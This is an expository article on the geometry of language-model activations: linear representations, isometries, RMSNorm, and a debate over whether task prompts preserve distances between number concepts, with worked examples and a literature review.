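# Linear directions and isometry in language models: does task context preserve the distances between concepts?

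## Directions, distances and isometries in the residual stream

A large language model turns each piece of its input text into a long list of numbers and computes its answer from these lists. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. They commonly work from the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept such as "female", "French" or "even number" corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Some also make the stronger assumption that a prompt setting a new task moves all the concepts together, without changing the distances and angles between them. Zhang, Lin and Chen (2026), in *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic*, call this the linear-isometric presumption and argue, from experiments with the whole numbers 1 to 200, that it fails when a model has to sort concepts into classes. "Linear" and "isometric" are separate properties, and much of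 the dispute depends on which one an experiment has tested.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, the embedding. (A vector here is just an ordered list of numbers.) A stack of layers then works on the vectors. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, process each position by itself. No layer replaces a vector. Each one adds its output to what is there already, so after layer $\ell$ the vector at a given position is

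$$x^{(\ell)} = \text{embedding} + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell,$$

where $o_k$ is the output of layer $k$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it through one linear projection and adds a result back through another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until some later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

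The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The GPT-J, Llama and Pythia models in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic, all use vectors with 4,096 entries. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position during one run, so in these models it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. To get a point for the number 7, a researcher puts 7 into a prompt, runs the model and records the vector at a chosen layer and token position. The arithmetic study recorded vectors at five depths, always at the final equals sign. A different layer or position would give a different point, so any claim about a concept's location depends on that choice.

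Elhage and colleagues observed that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates of trained models are still special to some degree, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so they are more natural to study than coordinates.

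### Inner product, cosine and distance

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries, $\langle x, y\rangle = \sum_k x_k y_k$. Everything else in elementary geometry follows from it. The length (or norm) of a vector is $\|x\| = \sqrt{\langle x, x\rangle}$, the distance between two points is $\|x-y\|$, and the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\langle x,y\rangle}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

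The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The vectors $x=(3,4)$ and $y=(4,3)$ both have length 5. Their inner product is 24, their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and the distance between them is $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. Doubling $y$ to $(8,6)$ increases the distance to about 5.4 but leaves the cosine at 0.96, because cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors.

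Many studies of the residual stream prefer cosines for this reason. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), which uses angles to detect harmful prompts, points out that each layer adds an output of unregulated size, so vectors get longer with depth. Euclidean distance then reflects this growth as well as any difference in meaning. The paper also assumes that a vector's direction encodes what a concept is, and its length only how strongly the concept is present. To avoid the same problem, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* ran one version of its analysis on activations rescaled to unit length.

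Cosine also has a weakness. It measures the angle between two concepts as seen from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero, so it can change if the origin moves, whereas distance does not. The main quantity in the number experiments, which Zhang and colleagues write as $S_{base}$, is the cosine between two concepts before the task prompt is added, so it also depends on the origin.

The formula above uses the Euclidean inner product, which is one choice among many. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training does not single it out.

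### RMSNorm

Transformers keep the growing vectors under control by normalising them at the entrance to each layer. Many models do this with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of an older method. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, the gain $g_k$:

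$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_k = g_k\,\frac{x_k}{\text{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2} = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}.$$

Before the gain is applied, every output has length exactly $\sqrt d$, which is 64 for a 4,096-dimensional stream. The operation moves each point along the line through the origin onto a sphere of that radius, and *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) makes this description precise. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid centred at the origin, so the length is strictly fixed only before that step.

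On the sphere, distance and cosine determine each other, because the squared distance between two points is $2d(1-\cos)$, but off the sphere they can disagree. Each layer normalises only the copy of the stream that it takes as input, so the stream itself stays unnormalised. Zhang and Sennrich also note that multiplying the input to RMSNorm by a positive constant doesn't change its output, but adding a constant vector can.

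### What the linear representation hypothesis asserts

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year alone. They complain that the papers use it to mean different things. Some use it to mean that every feature a network uses is a direction, others only that some features are. Researchers also differ on what "being a direction" means, and three forms of the claim cover most of the literature.

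The oldest kind of direction is the **constant offset**. In early word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though male and female words differed by one fixed vector $v$. Researchers now estimate such offsets by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting classes and subtracting one mean from the other; *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes this method. If adding the offset while the model runs changes its output in the expected way, they call the offset a steering vector. The pattern did not always hold, even in word embeddings. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of one collection of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") but under 30% of a larger one.

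To claim a **linear readout**, or linear probe, is to claim that some weighted sum of the coordinates, $w^\top x + b$, recovers a property of the input to within a stated error. Lee and colleagues insist that anyone making such a claim must specify the model, the place of measurement, the feature and the data. Their best example is a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% on the same activations when researchers redefined the feature as "my piece" or "your piece".

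The third form treats an activation as a **sum of feature directions**, $h = b + \sum_i a_i W_i$, where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how much of the feature is present. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, explain how a network could represent many more features than that through superposition. The number of *almost* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with $n$, and the interference between features stays tolerable if few are active at once.

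None of the three forms specifies the distance between one concept and another, and all three still hold under a transformation that can change those distances. Suppose every activation $h$ becomes $Ah + t$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $t$ any fixed vector. The offset $v$ becomes $Av$, which is still the same for every pair. The probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$ and, with an adjusted constant $b$, gives the same readings as before. Each feature direction $W_i$ becomes $AW_i$, with unchanged amounts $a_i$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work through these cases and conclude that no form of the hypothesis requires an inner product. The tests used as evidence do introduce one. For example, analogy tests are meant to check for a constant offset, but they usually pick the word with the highest cosine.

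A made-up example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream in which the first coordinate is a number's size and the second is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Then 2 is at (2, 0), 3 at (3, 1), 4 at (4, 0) and 5 at (5, 1). All three forms hold, because the step from an even number to the next odd one is always (1, 1), a threshold of 0.5 on the second coordinate separates even from odd, and every point is a weighted sum of a size direction and a parity direction. The distance from 2 to 3 is 1.41, and the distance from 2 to 4 is 2.

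Suppose a new prompt multiplies the second coordinate by ten, so that 3 moves to (3, 10) and 5 to (5, 10). The even-to-odd step is (1, 10) every time, a threshold of 5 on the second coordinate separates odd from even numbers, and the parity direction has only become longer. But the distance from 2 to 3 is now about 10, while the distance from 2 to 4 is unchanged, so the nearest neighbour of 2 is now 4 instead of 3. This linear map has changed the geometry a great deal, because it moves the odd numbers away from the even ones.

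In a real model, a probe constrains the geometry even less, because a probe with one output depends on a single direction out of thousands. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, makes the same point about concepts that vary continuously: the activations can trace any shape in the directions the probe doesn't use, and its accuracy will stay the same.

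### Isometries, similarity maps and affine maps

There is a geometric term for what the made-up prompt did to the numbers. Yao and colleagues group the relevant maps into three nested families. All the maps have the form $x \mapsto Ax + t$, and the families differ in which matrices $A$ they allow.

| Family | Form of the map | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Isometry | $Qx + t$, with $Q$ a rotation or reflection | every distance, and the angles between displacements |
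| Similarity map | $sQx + t$, with one scale factor $s>0$ | ratios of distances, the angles between displacements, and which of two points is nearer |
| Affine map | $Ax + t$, with any invertible $A$ | straight lines, parallels, the dimension of subspaces, constant offsets, linear readouts |

A strictly linear map has $t = 0$ and so fixes the origin, but interpretability papers usually call a map with a shift "linear" too. A translation, where $A$ is the identity and only $t$ acts, is an isometry but isn't strictly linear. Linear maps can also change distances. For example, the shear that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x+y,\; y)$ leaves the point (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). It keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, but the angle between the two points, seen from the origin, shrinks from 90 degrees to 45, and the distance between them from 1.41 to 1. The tenfold stretch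 of the parity coordinate, like the shear, is affine but not a similarity map. Doubling every coordinate would be a similarity map but not an isometry.

A translation preserves distances but can greatly change cosines. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0 and distance 1.41. Shifting both by (10, 10) moves them to (11, 10) and (10, 11), where the distance is still 1.41 but the cosine is 220/221, or about 0.995. Someone who looked only at cosines would conclude that two unrelated concepts had become nearly identical, when both had just moved by the same amount. The standard remedy is to subtract the average of all the points before computing cosines, which cancels the shift.

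RMSNorm belongs to none of the three families. It sends (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same point, which no invertible map can do. It also means that a translation can change distances after normalization. RMSNorm (without gain) puts the two points from the translation example 2 apart if it is applied before the shift, but 0.13 apart if it is applied after. A change of context could therefore be isometric in the residual stream and still give quite different distances in the next layer's normalized input.

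The families also differ in how easily an experiment can refute them. Two points are enough to show that a map is not an isometry, and three can rule out a similarity map. Affine maps are much harder to exclude. If 200 numbers are in general position in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some affine map will carry them to any other 200 positions, so a good fit means little until the map is tested on numbers not used to fit it.

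### The Gram–Schmidt step for two vectors

One more tool recurs throughout the dispute. Given a vector $v$ and a reference vector $x$, the Gram–Schmidt procedure splits $v$ into a part along $x$ and a part at right angles to it. First rescale $x$ to unit length, $\hat x = x/\|x\|$. Project $v$ on it to get the number $p = \langle v, \hat x\rangle$, subtract the part along $\hat x$, and divide what remains by its own length $q$:

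$$\hat u = \frac{v - p\,\hat x}{q}, \qquad q = \|v - p\,\hat x\|.$$

With $x = (3, 4)$ and $v = (2, 1)$, the unit vector $\hat x$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $p$ is 2. Subtracting (1.2, 1.6) from $v$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), which already has length 1, so this is $\hat u$. Its inner product with $\hat x$ is zero, as it must be for any $x$ and $v$ whatever. (If $v$ points exactly along $x$, nothing remains and $\hat u$ does not exist.)

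Zhang and colleagues apply the step with $x$ as a concept's original activation and $v$ as the movement that a task prompt causes. The resulting $\hat u$ depends on both vectors. For the point (4, 3) and the same $v = (2, 1)$, the procedure gives (0.6, −0.8). The cosine between the two concepts' $\hat u$ vectors is therefore 0.96, even though their movements are identical and have a cosine of 1.

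### From naming a number to sorting it

Experiments on numbers provide a concrete case. Zhang and colleagues report that neighbours such as 2 and 3 have very similar activations under a neutral prompt, which simply asks for the number back. A parity prompt requires different answers for 2 and 3, and the same answer for 2 and 200. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found that odd and even numbers form separate clusters under such a prompt, whether the input is a digit or a word, and that largely linear maps take one task's activations to another's. Neither finding determines what happens to the distances between numbers when the prompt changes from neutral to parity. The paper's picture of the clusters is a projection with one axis chosen to show the odd–even contrast, and in the made-up example above the two classes were separable both before and after the stretch. The whole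 set of numbers may have rotated or shifted rigidly, with parity already present in a direction that was unused under the neutral prompt. Alternatively, the parity prompt may have pushed the odd numbers away from the even ones. The answer may also depend on the inner product used to measure distance.

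## The view that task context preserves the relations between concepts

*The Representational Geometry of Number*, by Zhimin Hu, Lanhao Niu and Sashank Varma, proposes that tasks share the geometric relations between concepts, even though the concepts' positions can differ. For example, a model might keep 2 close to 3 and far from 200 in every task, but move the whole arrangement of numbers to another part of activation space when the task changes. What the model has learned about the order of the numbers would then carry over from one task to the next, and the tasks would rarely interfere with each other because each would have its own region. Researchers had made similar assumptions about word embeddings more than a decade earlier, and had then measured how well they held.

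### Word offsets

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors inside a recurrent neural network, a forerunner of the transformer. They extended the constant-offset idea to grammar, where "apple" minus "apples" should roughly equal "car" minus "cars". To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed $x_b - x_a + x_c$ and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. Their best vectors answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly, compared with a small fraction of a percent for random guessing. They answered 62% of the verb questions correctly and 24% of the adjective questions.

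If every plural sits at exactly its singular plus $v$, making a noun plural is a translation, which preserves distances, so "apples" and "cars" are exactly as far apart as "apple" and "car". The analogy test can't establish that the offset is exact, because it counts an answer as correct if the right word is the candidate nearest the predicted point, however far away that word is. Even by this lenient standard, the method failed on six questions out of ten.

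### Aligning two languages with a rotation

Researchers made the assumption explicit when they began to compare languages. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text. They plotted the vectors for "one" to "five" and "uno" to "cinco" in two dimensions, rotated the plots by hand to bring out the resemblance, and found that the words were arranged similarly. They suggested that a rotation and a scaling, which together make a similarity map, might connect the two languages.

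They fitted an unconstrained linear map, choosing the matrix $W$ to minimise $\sum_i \|Wx_i - z_i\|^2$ over 5,000 word pairs, where $z_i$ is the vector of the Spanish translation of word $i$. In their first experiments, the best English-to-Spanish matrix took vectors with 800 entries to vectors with 200. Such a matrix sends many directions to zero, so it can't preserve every distance in the English space. The correct Spanish word still came first for 33% of new words, and for 53% when they trained the vectors on billions of words.

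Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, argued that the matrix should be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. Together with a new way of choosing among candidate translations, this raised the share of correct first guesses from 34% to 43% for English and Italian. Finding the best orthogonal matrix is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Put the vectors of the source words in the columns of $X$ and those of their translations in the columns of $Y$. Then

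$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \|WX - Y\|_F = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = YX^\top,$$

and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The second equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes ($\Sigma$) and another rotation or reflection. The solution keeps $U$ and $V$ and discards the stretch.

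An orthogonal map can fit perfectly only if the two spaces are isometric. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, checked whether they are by linking each word to its nearest neighbours and comparing the resulting graphs. The graphs for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations did not match. For Spanish, the graphs matched in one of ten random samples of nouns. The researchers also tested a popular method that learns the map without a dictionary. It found the right Spanish word for 82% of English words, but its success rate for Estonian, Finnish and Greek was below 0.1%.

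These failures make the geometric difference look larger than it is. In about one run in ten, a different random seed raised all three languages to roughly the 33% reached for Turkish, so much of the trouble came from unstable training. When Søgaard and colleagues instead fitted an orthogonal map using words spelled identically in both languages, they got 31% for Estonian, 28% for Finnish and 43% for Greek. Graph matching is also a severe test, because a tiny change in distance can change a word's nearest neighbour.

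Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, used the Gromov–Hausdorff distance to measure how far the embedding spaces of two languages are from being isometric. It is the largest distance from a point in either cloud to the other cloud, once the two are aligned as closely as an isometry allows. Exact computation is intractable, so they estimated a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words in each language. The estimate was 0.17 for English and French, 0.44 for English and Russian, 0.50 for English and Hindi and 0.92 for English and Korean. Translation accuracy fell as the distance rose, with a correlation of 0.87 in absolute value for the method without a dictionary. They therefore replaced the strict orthogonality constraint with a soft penalty, which let the mapping depart from orthogonality where that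 improved the fit.

They concluded that isometry weakens as languages become less closely related. Later figures fit this less well. In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (2022), Tamil, which is unrelated to English, is closer to English (0.26) than German is (0.31) by the same kind of distance. By then researchers were treating isometry as a matter of degree, and *IsoVec* (2022) added terms to the training objective to make the spaces of two languages more alike.

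Distances are harder to preserve between two languages with separately trained vectors than between two prompts in one model, which share all their weights. A mismatch between English and Korean therefore doesn't predict a mismatch between a neutral prompt and a parity prompt. The English and Korean result also shows that a linear map can be useful for translation even when the distances don't match.

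### Numbers across tasks

Hu and colleagues applied the Procrustes method to tasks instead of languages. They used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen with further training on mathematics. For each task they wrote five sentences containing a number from 1 to 9, as a digit or as an English word. The tasks covered quantity ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparison, addition and multiplication, the next or previous number, parity and primality. They recorded the activation at the number, mostly three-quarters of the way through the layers, and rescaled it to unit length.

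A "task" here is a kind of sentence, and the model doesn't have to answer anything. This matters most for parity, because one of the sentences, "The set of odd numbers includes three", gives the class before the number. A true sentence of this form about 4 would contain "even" instead. The activation at the number may therefore contain information copied from the word "odd" or "even", without the model having computed the number's parity.

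Hu and colleagues first tested for a number line within each task. People compare two numbers faster when the numbers are far apart or differ by a large ratio, and for a fixed gap they compare small numbers faster than large ones. Psychologists take this as evidence for a compressed mental number line. Hu and colleagues used cosine similarity in place of reaction time and got nearly perfect fits for the effects of distance and ratio in both BERT and Qwen2.5-Math. The effect of size held across tasks in BERT but only for some tasks in Qwen2.5-Math. The researchers left parity and primality out of all three tests because these tasks "exhibit distinct structures".

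The Procrustes fit bears more directly on isometry, since it compares the arrangement of the numbers in one task with their arrangement in another. With the activations for two tasks in the rows of $X$ and $Y$, Hu and colleagues minimised

$$M^2 = \min_{s,\,R,\,t}\ \|sXR + \mathbf{1}t^\top - Y\|_F^2,$$

where $R$ is orthogonal, $s$ is a single scale factor and $t$ is a shift ($\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, which applies the shift to every number). These are exactly the similarity maps. The average residual was about 0.010. When they shuffled the numbers, so that the fit had to match 3 with 8, say, it rose to between 0.077 and 0.273.

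The comparison with shuffled numbers is essential because nine points that are all equally far apart fit perfectly under any relabelling. A small residual alone could therefore mean only that the numbers have little structure to preserve. A residual 8 to 27 times smaller than those for shuffled numbers shows that the arrangement of the numbers carries over between tasks, at least approximately. But the paper gives one average and no separate figure for pairs of tasks that include parity or primality, so a low average could hide a poor fit for those pairs.

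Hu and colleagues next asked whether the tasks use the same directions. For each task, they found the principal components, the orthogonal directions along which its activations vary most, and kept enough to explain about 95% of the variance. They then calculated how much of another task's variance lay along those components. In Qwen2.5-Math, this share was typically under 20%, though it reached 36–42% between "next number" and "previous number". Low overlap is compatible with isometry, because a rotation can move the activations into new directions without changing the distances between them.

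Their claim that linear maps connect the tasks rests mainly on a different method, SVCCA. It also starts from the principal components of two tasks, then finds weighted sums of each set that correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation was typically 0.80–0.90. SVCCA allows general linear maps, so it can't detect a change of distance that such a map produces. For example, when the earlier made-up prompt multiplies the parity coordinate by ten, every correlation between the two arrangements of the numbers 2 to 5 is 1, yet the best similarity map leaves about half of the squared spread unexplained.

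The Procrustes fit is evidence that relative distances are approximately preserved on average over tasks, while the SVCCA fit is evidence only of a linear relation. SVCCA correlations can also be high by chance when the number of components is large compared with the number of samples, and here nine numbers in five sentences give just 45 activations per task and format. Hu and colleagues report a shuffled baseline for Procrustes but none for SVCCA.

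Parity and primality, the two tasks that sort numbers into classes, had lower SVCCA scores than the other tasks. Hu and colleagues infer that a simple linear map can't fully align these two with the rest, and that they may involve some non-linear structure. The lower scores also count against isometry, because an exact rotation would give correlations of 1. This evidence is weak, since variation between the sentences could also lower the scores.

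Hu and colleagues also measured the angle between directions within these two tasks. They found a magnitude direction by linear regression and a parity direction from the difference between the class means. In Qwen2.5-Math, these directions were 88.8 degrees apart, so the model can represent a number's parity almost independently of its size. For primality, the angle was 68.8 degrees, which they attribute to composite numbers becoming more common as numbers grow.

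Using the numbers 1 to 9 may explain much of this. The odd and even numbers in that range both average 5, so subtracting the class means cancels any contribution that grows linearly with size. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so the same subtraction would give the primality direction a magnitude component even if the model stored the two separately. Measuring the angle between two features within one task also doesn't test whether distances stay the same when the task changes.

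The case for stable geometry is therefore strongest for counting, comparison, arithmetic and order, all of which depend on a number's size. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, July 2026) makes the same case for concepts in general.

### An argument from the architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers must represent many features linearly because of how they are built. A transformer reads the residual stream through fixed matrices at several points. The unembedding matrix converts the final vector into scores for the next token, and the value and output matrices in an attention layer determine what information it copies between positions. Suppose one such matrix can pick out a feature $f$, for example "France", in every context. Then there is a fixed vector $w_f$ such that

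$$o_f(c) = w_f^\top h(c),$$

where $h(c)$ is the activation in context $c$ and $o_f(c)$ is the output that depends on the feature. If two contexts require the same output, their activations must have the same projection on $w_f$ and can differ only at right angles to it. The information about $f$ therefore lies in a subspace that stays the same from context to context. They call this the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem.

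The argument assumes much of its conclusion, because Saurez and colleagues define a "communicable" feature as one that a single linear readout can recover in all contexts. Whether a model's features meet that definition has to be tested by experiment. They offer two kinds of evidence. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output with a non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then worked too. The experiment supports the idea that linear readouts encourage linear features. But ordinary transformers also contain MLP layers, which read the residual stream non-linearly, and they concede that features used in non-linear gating may behave differently.

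The second test used descriptions that don't name their subject, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86–98% of LLaMA3-8B's attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), depending on the dataset, the activation for a class name pointed more towards descriptions of its own class than towards those of other classes. So a class name and an indirect description of that class share a direction to some extent.

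Neither the theorem nor these tests support isometry. The theorem fixes only the projection on $w_f$, so two concepts could move much closer together or farther apart in the other directions without affecting the readout, as is true of any linear probe.

John Hewitt objects to an earlier step in arguments of this kind. His note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* concerns claims about the architecture in general and doesn't discuss this theorem. He accepts that a late activation is the sum of the outputs of earlier layers, but questions what it is linear in. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$, every later layer receives a different input and produces a different output. The activation at a later layer $\ell$ therefore doesn't change by just $v$ or by any simple function of $v$, mainly because of the non-linear step inside each MLP and the normalisation. Hewitt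 adds that the property is too general to be of much use, since the activations of a network without residual connections can be written as the same sort of sum, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on all the others.

Hewitt criticises a narrower claim than the linear representation hypothesis, which he explicitly sets aside. He agrees that adding a vector often changes a model's behaviour in a predictable way, and suggests that residual connections may make such behaviour easier to learn. But he argues that researchers have to show this by experiment and can't infer it from the architecture.

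The same reasoning applies to a change of prompt. A number's new activation always equals its old activation plus a displacement, since the displacement is the difference between the two. A rigid shift requires 2, 3 and 200 to have the same displacement. The additive form of the residual stream is no reason to expect this, because the later layers process each number non-linearly.

### Who holds the linear-isometric assumption?

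Zhang and colleagues write that researchers generally treat context as a shift and presume that distances between concepts "remain highly consistent before and after the transformation". They cite Hu, Niu and Varma for the observation behind this assumption, that task contexts "rigidly map" relations into new orthogonal subspaces.

The citation is partly fair. Hu and colleagues say that numbers keep a stable relational structure across tasks, and their Procrustes fit tests for a rigid map with rescaling. But they don't claim that this holds equally for every task. They excluded parity and primality from the tests of the number line, reported poorer alignment for both and raised the possibility of non-linear structure. Zhang and colleagues base their argument against isometry partly on these two tasks, and they cite Hu and colleagues' paper when they say that classification must separate similar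 numbers. The two groups disagree less about these tasks than *The Geometric Price of Discrete Logic* suggests when it describes a shattered paradigm.

It is hard to find anyone else who holds the assumption in full. The usual forms of the linear representation hypothesis don't require it. Park, Choe and Veitch, whom Zhang and colleagues also cite, propose a different inner product instead of taking Euclidean distances for granted. Saurez and colleagues need only a stable readout. The clearest adherents were the researchers who aligned languages with orthogonal matrices, but their assumption concerned separately trained word vectors. Hu, Niu and Varma defend a weaker version, that a change of task approximately preserves the relative distances between numbers, with parity and primality as possible exceptions.

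## The view that task context deforms the geometry

Zhang and colleagues argue that a task prompt has to increase some distances between concepts and reduce others before a model can sort the concepts into classes. They support this with an argument about what classification requires and a formula for how the cosine between two concepts changes when a prompt moves both.

### The argument from discrete classes

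A parity prompt requires a sharp boundary between 2 and 3, whose activations lie close together under a neutral prompt. An isometry would preserve that distance, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model must pull such neighbours apart. They add that orthogonal projections can't stretch or compress the distances between chosen pairs without disrupting the rest of the arrangement.

A short calculation makes the argument more exact. Suppose the model answers "even" when that word scores higher than "odd". Both scores are linear functions of the activation $y$ that comes out of the final normalisation, so their difference is $w^\top y$, with the same vector $w$ in every prompt. For the numbers 2 and 3,

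$$|w^\top y_2 - w^\top y_3| \le \|w\|\,\|y_2 - y_3\|.$$

For the model to answer confidently, $w^\top y_2$ must be at least some margin $m$ and $w^\top y_3$ at most $-m$, so the distance between the two activations must be at least $2m/\|w\|$. If the activations for 2 and 3 are closer than that under the neutral prompt, no isometry can move them far enough apart. Making all the activations longer doesn't help, because normalisation cancels the extra length.

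The conclusion depends on 2 and 3 starting too close together. A boundary between the classes can exist without any movement, because if 200 points are in general position in a space of thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the rest. The model's readout for "even" against "odd" is fixed, so the prompt still has to align the activations with it. A rotation could do that unless the even and odd activations started too close together to leave the readout enough margin.

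Also, 2 and 3 may not start out too close together. Under the neutral prompt, the model has to repeat the number, which requires 200 different answers, while parity requires two. If the activations come from the position where the model produces its answer, 2 and 3 must already be far enough apart under the neutral prompt for the model to choose the right one. The parity task may still require a stretch, but we can only establish that by measuring the distances.

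This kind of stretch is familiar from categorical perception in people, who tell two stimuli apart more easily when a category boundary runs between them than when the same physical difference falls within one category. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for the same effect in six models that read numerals in ordinary sentences. Cacioli compared two descriptions of the distances between numbers. The first used only the difference between their logarithms, and the second added a fixed amount when the numbers had different digit counts. The second fitted better at every layer in the main analysis of all six models. Its rank correlation with the measured distances was higher by 0.02 to 0.09 at the boundary between 9 and 10, and by 0.16 to 0.48 at the boundary between 99 and 100.

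This stretching comes from the way people write numbers and occurred without a task prompt. It makes the deformation view more plausible, since distances in a language model can jump at a category boundary. But it also means that numbers are unevenly spaced even without a logical task. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks is to decide whether a number is greater than 100, and that boundary almost coincides with the existing jump from two digits to three. Cacioli also found the jump in Llama, Mistral and Phi models that could not report which category a number belonged to, so a stretched boundary doesn't prove that a model can use the categories.

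### From a displacement to a rotation

The derivation follows one concept at a time. Let $x_i$ be the activation of concept $i$ under the neutral prompt and $x_i'$ its activation under the task prompt. The displacement is

$$\Delta_i = x_i' - x_i.$$

Subtracting the average displacement over all concepts, $V$, from each concept's displacement, $\Delta_i$, gives its specific displacement, $\Delta_i - V$. If the prompt gave every number the same displacement, all the specific displacements would be zero.

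Subtracting the average does not remove a rotation or reflection. The map that sends every $x$ to $-x$, for example, preserves all distances but displaces each concept differently. Displacements that differ between concepts are therefore compatible with an isometry. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* found such displacements in six model families, where context moved each word in its own direction and by its own amount. The most important single direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variance in the displacements.

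Write $v_i$ for the push on concept $i$ and $\hat x_i$ for its original direction. The Gram–Schmidt step takes away the part of the push that lies along $\hat x_i$, and the unit vector along the remainder is the innovation direction $\hat u_i$. Two numbers then describe the push completely: its size relative to the original activation, $\omega_i = \|v_i\|/\|x_i\|$, and its angle to the original direction, $\phi_i$. The new position is

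$$x_i + v_i = \|x_i\|\,(r_i\,\hat x_i + n_i\,\hat u_i), \qquad r_i = 1+\omega_i\cos\phi_i, \quad n_i = \omega_i\sin\phi_i.$$

Because $\hat x_i$ and $\hat u_i$ are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the vector in brackets:

$$N_i = \sqrt{r_i^2 + n_i^2}.$$

Dividing by the total length leaves only the new direction,

$$\hat x_i' = \cos\alpha_i\,\hat x_i + \sin\alpha_i\,\hat u_i, \qquad \cos\alpha_i = r_i/N_i, \quad \sin\alpha_i = n_i/N_i.$$

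The concept's vector has rotated by the angle $\alpha_i$ towards its innovation direction. Adding a vector along the original direction changes only the length. Adding one at right angles to the original, and three-quarters as long, rotates the concept by about 37 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues call this a rotation, which is correct for one vector. But each concept rotates in its own plane and through its own angle, so the set of concepts need not rotate rigidly, and the distances between them can change.

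The derivation and the experiments also differ in the push $v_i$, which is the full displacement $\Delta_i$ in the derivation and the specific displacement in the experiments. The algebra holds for both, but with the specific displacement the formula gives the direction of $x_i' - V$, the new activation with the shared shift removed. Removing the shift generally changes the cosines, so the formula can't recover the cosines between the model's actual activations from the measured innovation directions.

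### The gains in RMSNorm

Apart from a constant factor, dividing a vector by its length is what RMSNorm does before it applies the gains $g_k$. The gains stretch some coordinates more than others, so two vectors can have one cosine before them and another after. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by defining a weighted inner product,

$$\langle a, b\rangle_G = \sum_k g_k^2\,a_k b_k.$$

The weighted inner product of two vectors before the gains equals their ordinary inner product after the gains, because $(g_k a_k)(g_k b_k) = g_k^2 a_k b_k$. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but gains of 2 and 1 turn them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. The weighted inner product of the original vectors is 4 − 1 = 3 and their weighted lengths are both $\sqrt5$, so their weighted cosine is also 3/5 = 0.6.

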